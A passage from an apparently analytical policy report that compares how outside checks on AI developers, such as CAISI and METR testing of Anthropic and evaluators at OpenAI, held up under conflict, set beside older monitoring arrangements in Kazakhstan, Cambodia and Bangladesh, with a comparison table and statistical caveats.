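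It is unclear whether CAISI continued to test Anthropic's models after February, or on what terms. The order required agencies to stop using the models, but officials could have disagreed about whether that included testing. The agreement was voluntary, so either side could have let the work lapse, and neither was required to tell the public.

The administration was also not entirely aligned on Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). In early September, Michael insisted that the label still applied, a day after Lutnick's comments seemed to suggest otherwise. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, so it may not have shared the Pentagon's hostility.

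The government continued to make security judgements about Anthropic's models. In June, in a separate matter, it told the company to shut off access to two of them for users abroad (Fortune, 2026). Officials may have based that decision on tests by CAISI, on intelligence or on neither.

Even if testing continued, many readers would have suspected that any report of a serious flaw was meant to help the Pentagon's case in court. A favourable result would have embarrassed another part of the same government.

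Nonprofit checks of Anthropic continued. METR examined the company's systems in March, soon after the dispute became public, and gained employee-level access in October. METR did not need federal permission, and Anthropic had reasons to want a credible outside examiner while the government was calling it untrustworthy. Despite their bitter dispute over one use of its models, Anthropic and the government also made safety commitments to each other when the company signed the White House Accord with President Trump four days after losing its appeal.

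### Seven cases compared

The table sets these four disputes beside the three older ones. The ratings are rough, and other people could reasonably change several of them.

| Arrangement and conflict | Access that cannot be withdrawn at will | Secure funding | Evidence held outside the company or state being checked | Freedom to publish and disclose redactions | Neutral way to settle disputes | What happened to the checking |
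|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdogs and OpenAI's subpoenas | Yes, to published material | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, a court, but an expensive one | Continued |
| Evaluators at OpenAI after the dismissals | No | Partly | Little | Partly | No | Continued, with less access than an employee has |
| US AI Safety Institute and the change of government | No | No | Little | Unclear | No | Continued under a new name and mandate |
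| CAISI and Anthropic during the Pentagon dispute | No | No | Little | Unclear | Not for testing | Unclear |
| NRDC in Kazakhstan | No | Partly, from donors | Yes | Yes | No | Interrupted, then moved farther away |
| Global Witness in Cambodia | No | Partly, from donors | Yes | Yes | No | Lost its official role but kept publishing |
| Bangladesh Accord | Partly | Yes, from the brands | Yes | Mostly | Yes, between brands and unions | Continued under a body that included factory owners |

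The survival of the checkers' work is most clearly linked to whether they held evidence outside the party being checked. In all four cases where they did, they could keep informing the public after the conflict began, even when the other side wanted them gone. This is partly true by definition, since people who hold their own evidence can usually publish it. The evaluators at OpenAI and the government's testers had little evidence of their own, and where their work continued, it was because the developer kept cooperating.

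The two arrangements with a neutral forum also survived. Arbitration gave the unions in Bangladesh a way to make brands pay for repairs. The Midas Project's trouble, however, came from the court, and the judge's doubts about OpenAI's demands gave it only some protection. A forum probably helps a small checker only if the checker can afford to appear there, for instance because the losing side pays or somebody provides free lawyers.

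Funding has a weaker connection to whether a group survives or keeps an official role. Steady donor support did not save Global Witness's official role. The Midas Project survived on very little money, but it had one employee and relied mostly on public documents. A team that needed months inside a developer could hardly work on $75,000 a year.

These cases show little about the value of secure access, because hardly anyone had it. The watchdogs had secure access only to published material. The brands' promise to drop uncooperative factories gave the Accord some security, until a Bangladeshi court ordered its office to close.

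The NRDC and Global Witness have the same ratings on all five features but had different outcomes. The Soviet leadership wanted the NRDC to stay because its presence supported the Soviet case for a test ban. The Cambodian government had accepted Global Witness under pressure from donors and wanted a more compliant monitor. The five features don't cover whether the monitored party benefits from being monitored, which may have mattered more than any of them.

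With so few cases, a feature can also appear to matter by luck. Suppose four of seven arrangements survived, and each of five features was present in four of the seven, chosen at random. A given feature would match the outcomes in at least five of the seven cases about 37% of the time (13 of the 35 possible ways to distribute it). The chance that at least one of the five would match that well is about 90%, even though none had any effect.

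The cases are not independent either. OpenAI is the developer in two of the rows, and CAISI or its predecessor is the tester in two others. The AI disputes are also recent, and an arrangement that has lasted two months after a dispute may not last two years. The Bangladesh Accord had been running for five years before a court ordered it to leave the country.

All seven conflicts drew enough attention for someone to write about them. The comparison therefore misses quiet endings, such as a developer letting a contract lapse. These could be common, and including them would probably make voluntary access look less durable.
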